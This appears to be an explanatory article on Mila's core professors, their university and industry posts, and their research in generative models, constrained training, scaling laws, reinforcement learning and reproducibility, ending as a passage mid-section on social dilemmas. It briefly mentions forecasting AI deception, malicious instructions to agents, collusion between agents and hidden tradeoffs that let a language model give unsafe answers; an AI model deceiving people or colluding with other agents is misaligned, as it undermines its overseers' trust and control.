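# Mila's core professors: what they research and who among them works on AI safety

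## The professors, their posts and their employers

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a nonprofit research centre in Montreal for machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by adjusting itself to data. Its professors work for universities, and some also work for technology companies. Its leading professors include Aaron Courville, Pascal Vincent, Doina Precup, Joelle Pineau, Christopher Pal, Simon Lacoste-Julien, Irina Rish and Blake Richards. Their research subjects include programs that generate images and text, the mathematics of training, agents that learn by trial and error, and how AI compares with the brain.

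### From one laboratory to eight universities

In 1993, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, founded the laboratory that became Mila. According to Mila, the laboratory became a joint venture of the Université de Montréal and McGill University in 2017, in close collaboration with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. It became a nonprofit organisation in 2018 and opened new premises in the Mile-Ex district in 2019. It also includes professors from Université Laval, the Université de Sherbrooke, the École de technologie supérieure and Concordia University.

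Canada's government announced funding for a national AI strategy in its March 2017 budget, the same year as the partnership. Mila, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto carry out much of the strategy, and CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, coordinates them. The government has since updated the strategy. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, put the new commitments to the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute at more than $200 million.

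In autumn 2025 Mila reported having more than 140 professors. Its *2024-25 Impact Report* lists 1,222 student researchers as of October 2025, along with 657 research projects and 725 peer-reviewed articles from the preceding year. For 2022–23 the institute had reported 905 students, interns and research assistants, and close to 300 publications. The categories differ slightly between the two years, so the growth in publications may be partly due to how Mila counted them.

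Bengio stepped down as scientific director in March 2025 to launch LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*. LawZero researches AI systems that are safe by design. Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal filled in from May, and in September Mila appointed Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's who had run Google Brain's Montreal laboratory, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. Valérie Pisano was still president and chief executive in October 2026. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* names Pierre Boivin as chairman of the board.

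### Members and chairs

A core academic member is a professor who works for a partner university and whose main research home is Mila. Associate academic members are also professors but have a looser tie to Mila. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* lists two roboticists, AJung Moon as a core member and David Meger as an associate member. Industry members are researchers who belong to Mila through a company job, and they can also be core or associate.

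These labels don't reliably indicate who works at a company. Precup is a core academic member and runs an office of Google DeepMind. Vincent, who works at Meta, was also a core academic member until Mila announced that he would become a core industry member.

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a federal research award that CIFAR administers, and it is separate from Mila membership. Holders serve five-year terms and stay on their university's staff. The money helps universities and institutes pay for faculty and their laboratories (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*). It also supports the training of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and holders have long-term flexibility in how they use it (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*).

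In May 2026 CIFAR committed $24 million to 42 new and renewed chairs, which brought the total across the country to 143. The 42 chairs average about $570,000 each, or about $114,000 a year over a full term, though individual awards may differ. Five of them were renewals at Mila, including Larochelle's. The round used up the rest of CIFAR's $162.2 million for the programme, but in October 2026 Mila announced chairs for five more of its members. Courville, Precup and Pal all hold chairs, as does David Krueger, a core academic member who works on AI alignment.

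### Where the eight professors work

The dates in the table show when a public source last confirmed the post, or when the professor started in it. A dash means that no post was confirmed, though the professor may still hold one.

| Professor | University | Field | Current second post | Earlier industry post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Courville | Université de Montréal | Deep learning, generative models, multi-agent learning | Scientific director, IVADO (confirmed November 2026) | – |
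| Pascal Vincent | Université de Montréal (adjunct) | Representation learning | Research scientist, Meta (confirmed February 2026) | – |
| Doina Precup | McGill | Reinforcement learning | Head of Google DeepMind's Montreal office (confirmed October 2026) | – |
| Joelle Pineau | McGill | Reinforcement learning | Cohere (since August 2025) | Head of AI research, Meta |
| Christopher Pal | Polytechnique Montréal | Computer vision, generative and language models | Distinguished researcher, ServiceNow Research; interim co-scientific director, IVADO (both confirmed March 2026) | – |
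| Simon Lacoste-Julien | Université de Montréal | Optimisation, constrained learning | Samsung (unconfirmed for 2026) | – |
| Irina Rish | Université de Montréal | Scaling laws, continual learning | – | IBM, two decades |
| Blake Richards | McGill | Neuroscience and AI | Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team (no date) | – |

On this evidence, five of the eight professors (Vincent, Precup, Pineau, Pal and Richards) hold a post at a company, two of them at Google. Lacoste-Julien would be a sixth if his tie to Samsung still holds. The remaining two are Courville and Rish, and Rish came to the university after a long career in industry.

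Courville's second post is at IVADO, a research consortium rather than a company. Its partners are the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill, so its membership overlaps heavily with Mila's. Professors do research at Mila, while IVADO funds projects and new professorships across its partners with money from the federal Canada First Research Excellence Fund. One of its projects is a group on AI safety and alignment. IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025) describes a coming cohort of more than 40 people under its current initiative, R³AI, short for robust, reasoning and responsible AI.

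IVADO appointed Courville scientific director in April 2025 to succeed Bengio, who stayed on as special adviser (IVADO, 2025). The director sets the consortium's research strategy, builds ties with companies and universities, and starts interdisciplinary projects. In March 2026, IVADO made Pal interim co-scientific director, responsible for scientific and international activities (*Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director*, 2026). Mila's *Aaron Courville* profile still listed Courville as scientific director in November, and it is unclear how the two titles relate.

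Courville has no company post, but Microsoft Research, Samsung, Hitachi, Meta, Sony and Google have all funded his research, according to the same profile.

Pineau led Meta's AI research division and was the public face of its policy of releasing models openly. In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that she was stepping down (*Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach*, Fortune, 2025). That August she joined Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, as its chief AI officer. Vincent was still on Meta's Fundamental AI Research team in February 2026 and held an adjunct professorship at the Université de Montréal, according to Mila's *Pascal Vincent* profile.

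The most recent record of Rish, Richards and Lacoste-Julien is Mila's programme for NeurIPS 2026, one of the field's main conferences, which includes a paper from each of them (Mila, 2026). Rish's is on the theory of network layers, Richards's on modelling how rodents move, and Lacoste-Julien's on optimising deep networks. The papers show that all three are active researchers, but not who pays their salaries.

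Little is public about how any of them divide their time. Mila's *Doina Precup* profile lists her McGill professorship and her DeepMind job but gives no hours or percentages for either. Vincent's adjunct title and industry membership suggest that Meta is his main employer. No figures are known for Pal, Pineau and Richards, and the phrase "main research home" in the definition of a core academic member does not specify a share of the working week.

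### Neural networks, losses and gradients

All eight professors work with neural networks or on the theory of how they learn. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that turns every negative number into zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. "Deep" learning is learning with many such layers.

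A new network starts with random weights and gives useless answers. To improve it, a programmer needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. If the network predicts house prices, the loss on one house could be the square of the difference between the predicted price and the true one. Training is then a search for weights that make the average loss over many examples small. With θ for all the weights together, f(x; θ) for the network's answer to input x, and y for the right answer, the quantity to reduce is

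L(θ) = average over the examples of loss(f(x; θ), y).

The search goes by slopes. For each weight there is a slope that tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the full list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L(θ). Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

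Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and its answer to x is w times x. The one training example has x = 2 and y = 6. The model answers 2, so the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is 2(wx − y)x, or −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the answer becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3, where the loss is zero. Real networks can have billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all their slopes in one pass from the last layer back to the first. To save time, each step normally uses a small random batch of examples instead of all of them.

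A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

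### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is for problems where nobody can supply the right answer at each step but somebody can score the result. An agent, such as a program that plays a game, observes its situation (the state) and takes an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, usually written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern work the policy is often a neural network, and training changes its weights.

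The aim is a high total reward over time, which may mean accepting a poor reward now for a better one later. Researchers commonly count later rewards for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the total. Policy gradient methods let the agent act, compare the total reward it earned with the total expected, and adjust the weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely. Another family of methods estimates Q, the total reward that will follow from each action in each state, and favours the actions with the highest estimates.

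Unlike learning from a fixed set of examples, both depend on data that the agent's own choices produce, so an agent that never tries an action learns nothing about it.

Developers often combine the two kinds of training in language models, first training a model to predict text and then training it further by RL. In the RL stage, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where quality is a matter of judgement, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, but those scores are only an estimate of what people want.

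## Learning from data: generative models, constraints and scaling laws

### Learning by removing noise

Unlike text, an image has no obvious next token to predict. In 2008 Pascal Vincent and colleagues published another way to get training targets from unlabelled data, which is to damage an example and train a network to restore the original.

They called the network a denoising autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers (the code), and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. If the code is large enough, the network can reach a loss of zero by copying its input, without learning anything useful. Vincent's version corrupts the input first, for example by setting a random share of the pixels to zero, and the loss compares the output with the clean original, so copying no longer works. The network can only fill in a missing pixel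 from the pixels around it, so it has to learn regularities in the data, such as that edges tend to continue. Researchers then reused the encoder as a starting point for other tasks, such as classification.

In 2011 Vincent worked out what this training teaches a network about the data as a whole. Let p(x) be the probability density of the data, which is high where real examples are common. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x). As *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) explains, this gradient is taken with respect to the data point x, not the network's weights, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

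The score, which is the gradient of the log density, is easier to learn than the density itself. A density must add up to 1 over all possible images, so a network's outputs would have to be divided by their total, which nobody can compute for a large network. That total is the same for every image, so it does not affect the score.

Nobody knows the true score of a collection of photographs either, so a network can't learn it by direct comparison. Vincent's solution, denoising score matching, gets a usable target from the noise. Take a clean example x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get a noisy version x̃. The density of x̃ given x is a bell curve centred on x, and the gradient of its logarithm is (x − x̃)/σ². The network s receives only x̃, and training minimises

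average of ½ ‖s(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖².

Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the same loss in a general form that does not assume Gaussian noise.

Suppose x = 1.0, the noise moves it to x̃ = 1.4, and σ = 0.5. The target is (1.0 − 1.4)/0.25 = −1.6, and its negative sign means it points back towards the data.

A single target like this can differ from the score, because the same x̃ could have come from a different clean point. If x had been 1.8, the target would have been +1.6. If the two clean points are equally likely, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of their targets, which is zero. This is the correct score, because the density of the noisy data is flat midway between the two points. In general, this averaging gives exactly the score of the noisy data, which is a blurred version of the clean data's score. More noise blurs it more.

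This also explains the older autoencoder. If a network trained on squared error restores x̃ to r(x̃), then (r(x̃) − x̃)/σ² estimates the score.

Diffusion models, the basis of many current image generators, use this objective at many noise levels. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the direction of the estimated score as the noise level falls. The early, high-noise steps settle the rough layout, and the later ones fill in the detail. Tomczak, in *A Crash Course in Diffusion-based Models*, multiplies the score by −σ so that the network predicts the noise in units of σ. In the example above, the new target is −0.5 × −1.6 = 0.8, which matches the actual noise of 0.4, or 0.8 times σ.

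### Two networks in competition

Aaron Courville helped to develop a different kind of image generator, which for several years was the leading one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it, with Courville and Bengio among the authors. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. The authors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The game is

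min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a real image. Training alternates between steps that change D to raise this quantity and steps that change G to lower it.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data is the density of real images and p_G that of generated ones. An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones gets 0.75. If the generator matches the data exactly, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only solution when the networks have unlimited capacity, which real networks lack.

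In practice, training often failed. Early generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. If it gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw output has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the generator barely changes. The 2014 paper recommended training the generator to raise log D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. Another failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) traces both problems to an imbalance between the two networks, since a discriminator that is too strong leaves the generator without a useful gradient, and a generator that is too strong can exploit the discriminator's weaknesses.

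In 2017, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein GAN, which changed how the game measures the difference between real and generated data. If every real point lies at 0 and every generated point at θ, the value of the original game against a perfect discriminator is the same for every θ other than 0, so the generator has no slope to follow. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of mass times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. Here it is |θ|, which falls steadily as θ approaches 0. To measure it, the Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The method works only if the critic's output never changes faster than its input, a condition called 1-Lipschitz. Arjovsky's group enforced a version of this by clipping every weight to a small range.

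Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that the clipping itself caused trouble. Courville was the senior author. They trained 12-layer networks with three different clipping ranges, and in each case the gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipped critics also learned functions that were too simple to capture the shape of the data. Their replacement, the gradient penalty, acts on the critic's slope directly. The critic minimises

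L = average D(G(z)) − average D(x) + λ · average (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)².

The point x̂ lies at a random position on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and ∇D(x̂) is the gradient of the critic's output with respect to x̂. The penalty pushes the length of this gradient towards 1, which is its value almost everywhere for an ideal critic. With λ = 10, the value used in all the paper's experiments, a gradient of length 1.5 adds 10 × (1.5 − 1)² = 2.5 to the loss.

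To test stability, they drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on small images with both the standard GAN loss and the gradient penalty. They judged success by the Inception score, which is high when a separate classifier recognises the generated images confidently and finds many different classes. At a threshold of 5, 189 designs succeeded with the gradient penalty and 42 with the standard loss. At a threshold of 9, none succeeded with either. They had chosen the range of designs to show where their method works, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. The gradient penalty mainly improved reliability, and image quality for the same design was about the same as with a standard GAN.

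The penalty acts only at the sampled points and leaves much of the space unchecked, according to *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018). It also penalizes slopes below 1, even though the Lipschitz condition allows them. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) reports more stable training with a penalty only on slopes above 1. Gulrajani's group had found the two-sided version slightly better in early tests, which they did not pursue.

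Diffusion models and autoregressive models have since displaced GANs in most image generation. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. *StarVector* (Rodriguez, Puri et al., 2023) cites these two families for recent results. They probably displaced GANs because both have a fixed target in training, whereas in a GAN each network's target changes whenever the other network does. GANs are still faster than diffusion models, because a GAN's generator needs a single pass and a diffusion model usually needs many. Courville's interests still include deep generative models, according to Mila, alongside his work on cooperation between learning agents.

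### Images as code

Christopher Pal co-authored StarVector, a model that generates images by writing SVG code, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. The SVG format describes a picture as a list of shapes instead of a grid of pixels, so the picture stays sharp at any size. Older programs convert pixels to SVG by tracing outlines. They may describe a circle as a long chain of curves rather than with the single command "circle", and they turn lettering into shapes that can't be edited as text.

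StarVector treats the conversion as a language-modelling problem. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network called an adapter converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same form as a language model's own tokens. A language model already trained on program code receives the image tokens first, then writes the SVG one token at a time. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the correct SVG code and does not compare pixels. The larger version has 8 billion weights and uses 576 image tokens per picture. Rodriguez's team trained it on about 2.1 million SVG files from public code repositories, each paired with its rendered image.

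StarVector had the highest DinoScore on six of eight benchmarks for converting images to SVG, all except the two emoji sets. Its files averaged about 3,000 tokens, compared with about 18,000 for LIVE, a method that adjusts curves until they match the pixels. LIVE had lower pixel-by-pixel error.

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed DinoScore themselves. It compares two pictures by the features that a separate vision network extracts from them, so a shape that is one pixel out of place barely lowers the score. Comparing models by DinoScore somewhat favours StarVector, because it writes five candidates for each picture and keeps the one with the best DinoScore. Human judgements are better evidence, and in 1,948 comparisons by 30 people, the participants strongly preferred StarVector's output. Their choices also agreed with DinoScore far more closely than with pixel error. StarVector is limited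 to 16,000 tokens, which is too few for complex drawings. It is also slow, averaging 74 seconds per image, compared with a tenth of a second for the tracing program VTracer.

### Constraints instead of penalties

The gradient penalty turns a constraint on the critic into an extra term in the loss, and someone has to choose that term's weight. Such penalties are common in deep learning, but Simon Lacoste-Julien argues that they are often the wrong choice when a requirement must be met.

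Let f(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ, and let g(θ) be a quantity that must not exceed a limit ε, such as the share of weights that are not zero. The usual approach is to pick a number c and minimise f(θ) + c·g(θ). The limit ε appears nowhere in this formula. The developer trains the network, checks g, changes c and trains again. The alternative is to minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε, which is equivalent to

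min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: f(θ) + λ (g(θ) − ε).

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts. If g exceeds the limit, the maximum over λ is infinite, so no solution of the whole problem can break the constraint. In practice the program alternates an ordinary gradient step on θ with the update

new λ = max(0, λ + η (g(θ) − ε)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 50% non-zero weights, the network has 80%, and η = 0.1. Then λ rises by 0.03, and the next steps on θ put more pressure on the number of weights. If the share later falls to 40%, λ falls by 0.01 and the pressure eases. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ never moves.

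Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make three arguments for the constrained version. One is that sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. Its solution is π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the constraint, and 0 for any c above 1, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary and leaves cos x at 1. At c = 1 the two are tied, so no value of c gives π/6. This can happen because the functions are not convex, and deep networks' losses usually aren't convex either.

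Another argument is that tuning c can take many training runs. In one task, the average predicted probability of a class had to be at least 70%. The authors tried 20 values of c across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. At the target, the constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalised one. The authors concede that a finer search would probably have found a working c, but they point out that each attempt is a full training run, whereas the multiplier added only about 2% to 5% to the time of a run in their tests.

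The remaining argument is about accountability. Lowering c relaxes a requirement just as raising ε does, but it looks like routine tuning. A developer could therefore let a language model give a few unsafe answers in exchange for more helpfulness, with no stated limit to reveal it.

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and exempt penalties on the violation itself, so their criticism largely doesn't apply to the gradient penalty, which punishes departures from a slope of 1. The constrained method can also be hard to run. In a deep network, each batch gives only a noisy estimate of g, and λ may oscillate or diverge. The simple update fails even on the cosine example, where the researchers had to add a damping term with its own settings to tune. A network that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data. This problem applies to penalties too,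 and it matters most for safety requirements.

Lacoste-Julien's group also maintains Cooper, a free library for constrained training in PyTorch, a standard deep learning toolkit. The user writes code for the loss and the constraints, and Cooper stores the multipliers and carries out both kinds of update. It includes damped multiplier updates and a technique for constraints that have no usable gradient. In *Cooper*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) advise against using the library when a dedicated algorithm exists for a problem's special structure. They also cite work outside Mila by Josef Dai and colleagues, who used constrained optimisation in 2024 to balance helpfulness against harmfulness in language models.

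### Scaling laws and their breaks

Researchers can test a method cheaply on a small network, but the best method at small scale is often not the best at large scale. Irina Rish studies how to predict the difference. A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's performance to a quantity such as the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing power used in training. The standard form is

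y = a + b x^(−c),

where y is the error, x is the quantity that grows, and a is the error that remains however large x becomes. If c = 0.5, four times as much data halves the part of the error above a. With a subtracted and both axes logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −c.

Many real curves bend. A network may show almost no progress on a task and then improve quickly. In double descent, the error falls, rises for a while and falls again. The standard form can only fall, and always at a slowing pace. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a group that included Rish and David Krueger, added a factor for each bend, or break:

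y = a + b x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ fᵢ), for i = 1 to n.

Here n is the number of breaks, dᵢ is the position of break i, cᵢ is the change of slope there, and fᵢ sets how gradual the break is. The factor for break i is close to 1 when x is far below dᵢ and close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ) when x is far above it. With c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.4, the error falls as x^(−0.1) before the first break and as x^(−0.5) after it. If cᵢ is negative enough, the error rises after break i, as it does in double descent.

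With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. The researchers therefore fitted it to smaller scales and tested its predictions on held-out larger ones. It predicted better than four other formulas on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The runners-up were best on 14% and 10%, respectively. These figures compare the formulas with each other but do not measure how large the remaining errors were.

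The formula can't predict a sharp break from far away, because the curve before the break contains almost no trace of it. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance changed abruptly at about 415 training examples, and the formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated data with no random variation, they still needed points up to about 415. This matters for safety because they hoped the formula would help to forecast new capabilities and behaviours such as deception, and a sudden change well beyond the largest existing model could still come without warning.

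In May 2026 Rish, Krueger and two co-authors extended the formula to several quantities at once, such as the numbers of weights, training steps and examples. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) also covers settings, such as the learning rate, that hurt performance when they are too high or too low. The new formula predicted best on 61% of 23 vision tasks and on eight of nine language tasks. A simplified version of it came second in both groups, and the two formulas from earlier research came first on none of the tasks. The new formula still needs data points close to each break.

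Research on scaling needs large models that researchers can examine, but few universities can afford to train them. Rish obtained computing time from the US Department of Energy, including a 2023 award under its INCITE programme for the Scalable Foundation Models project. According to the website of her Autonomous AI Lab, she led open-source projects to build foundation models (large general-purpose networks) on the supercomputers Summit and Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The lab also studies malicious instructions to AI agents and collusion between agents.

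A recent experiment by Rish and colleagues shows another way small or short tests can mislead, since a training run that is behind partway through can finish ahead. They studied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, and applied it for only part of the training of language models with 162 million to 3.4 billion weights. They chose a schedule on the smallest model and used it unchanged on one with 1.4 billion weights. When the decay stopped, that model's loss was 0.26 higher than without any decay. It caught up only after 73% of the training and finished with a loss 0.028 lower than the run without decay, according to the abstract on Mila's *Irina Rish* profile.

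## Learning from reward, alone and among other agents

### Actions that last many steps

An agent in reinforcement learning usually chooses one small action at a time. A robot may need thousands of motor commands to leave a building, and if the only reward is at the exit, it learns slowly which of them helped. Doina Precup has worked since the 1990s on agents that learn and plan in larger units. Sutton, Precup and Singh called these units options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option has a start condition (the states in which the agent may begin it), a policy to follow, and a stopping rule β(s) (the probability of stopping in each state s). In their example, "open the door" can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so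 the agent can choose between actions and longer options in the same way.

The agent learns how much each option is worth in each state. Suppose it starts option o in state s, and the option stops k steps later in state s′. The update is

new Q(s, o) = Q(s, o) + α [r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)],

where r is the discounted reward collected along the way, α is a step size, and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. If an option takes three steps and earns nothing on the way, the best option afterwards is worth 10, and γ = 0.9, then the target is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. With an old estimate of 5 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 6.145. A single update has carried information back over three steps.

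Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They wrote eight options by hand, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of planning with these options produced a complete and optimal policy, whereas two rounds with single steps gave accurate values only within two cells of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it reliably, so the agent also needed single steps.

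Someone still had to design the options. The option-critic method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2017, learns them from the task's reward, and the user chooses only how many to learn. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) derived one gradient for the policy inside each option and another for its stopping rule. The stopping-rule gradient depends on the difference between the value of continuing with the current option and the expected value of choosing afresh. If continuing is worth 6 and a fresh choice is worth 8, the update makes stopping in that state more likely. If the current option is worth more, the update makes stopping less likely and the option lasts longer (*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, 2026).

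In the four rooms, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nothing in the program marked doorways as useful. After the goal moved, the agent recovered faster than two agents that used only single steps. On Atari games, it beat an earlier deep RL system, DQN, in three games out of four. However, the options tended to shrink during training, because single actions are enough to solve any task and long options earn no extra reward. Bacon and colleagues countered this with a small bonus for continuing an option. They also dropped the start condition from the 1999 definition by assuming that every option is available everywhere, and they called this assumption perhaps the biggest remaining limitation.

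Precup's recent work returns to the question of which options are worth considering in which state. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines an affordance as a state paired with an option that is likely to have its intended result in that state. "Pick up the block" is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. An agent that plans ahead needs a world model to predict the results of its actions. A partial world model makes predictions only for affordances.

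Affordances can shorten the search enormously. If only one sequence of five options solves a task and the agent has 20 options at each step, random search needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts on average. With four affordances per step, it needs 1,024. But if the affordances leave out an option that the task requires, the search never succeeds. To avoid this, Khetarpal and colleagues give the excluded options a small probability, and they prove that their method of adjusting it is worse than the best setting for each task by at most a modest factor. They also prove that an agent which reliably completes long sequences of tasks must encode a partial world model in its policy. That model's typical error shrinks with the square root of the sequence length.

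They tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. One language model both listed the affordances and predicted the result of each option. With three blocks and a budget of four simulated searches, a full world model never found a reward, whereas the partial model needed 2.75 searches on average. The partial model did not reduce the number of calls to the language model, using 43 compared with the full model's 40. With seven blocks, the partial model's average reward was 0.21 and the full model's was −0.84, but the partial model's standard deviation was 0.62. These averages come from only four random seeds, and Precup and Joelle Pineau had helped to show years earlier that results from so few seeds can be misleading.

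### How much of a result is luck

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In RL, it affects the network's initial weights and the agent's random choices, which affect the data the agent learns from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a policy gradient method, to train an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They changed only the seed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The groups differed significantly on a standard statistical test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). If the groups had been two different algorithms, a researcher would have concluded that one was better.

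This was a single split, so it shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep RL papers that Henderson's group reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also ran more trials and reported only the best ones.

Implementation and network size, like seeds, were hidden influences on the scores. Three public implementations of TRPO, with the same network design, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. With another algorithm, PPO, switching to a larger network lowered the score from 2,201 to −1,180. A new method could therefore appear to beat an old one just because the old one was poorly implemented or tuned.

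Pineau helped to turn these lessons into conference policy. In 2019 NeurIPS required every author to fill in a reproducibility checklist, covering details such as error bars and how the experiments were run. Under a new policy, it also expected, but did not require, code to be released with accepted papers on new algorithms, and it invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

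The checklist may not deserve much of the credit, since the code policy started at the same time. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% that year with its own code policy. Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper, and researchers answered for 36% of submissions that error bars did not apply to their results. Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers.

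Sharing code seems to matter for reproducibility. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) cites reproduction success rates of 86% for papers that share both code and data and 33% for papers that share only data. It also found that the share of empirical papers with both rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024 across five conferences. That trend may have reversed since. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) found that code sharing fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, including NeurIPS. Releasing code is still largely voluntary at NeurIPS. Under its current checklist, reproduced in *probly* (2026), reviewers should not reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to its contribution.

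### Why learning agents defect

Running more seeds helps to measure a method but does not fix one that reliably learns the wrong thing. Aaron Courville studies social dilemmas, where this happens. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, but both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

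When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can earn a player more points than defecting, because each can punish the other's defections later. Agents trained with ordinary RL tend not to learn to cooperate, because the update treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment and ignores how that agent will learn from what happens. Early in training, neither agent reliably reciprocates cooperation, so defecting earns each of them more and they do it more often, until both get only 1 point per round.

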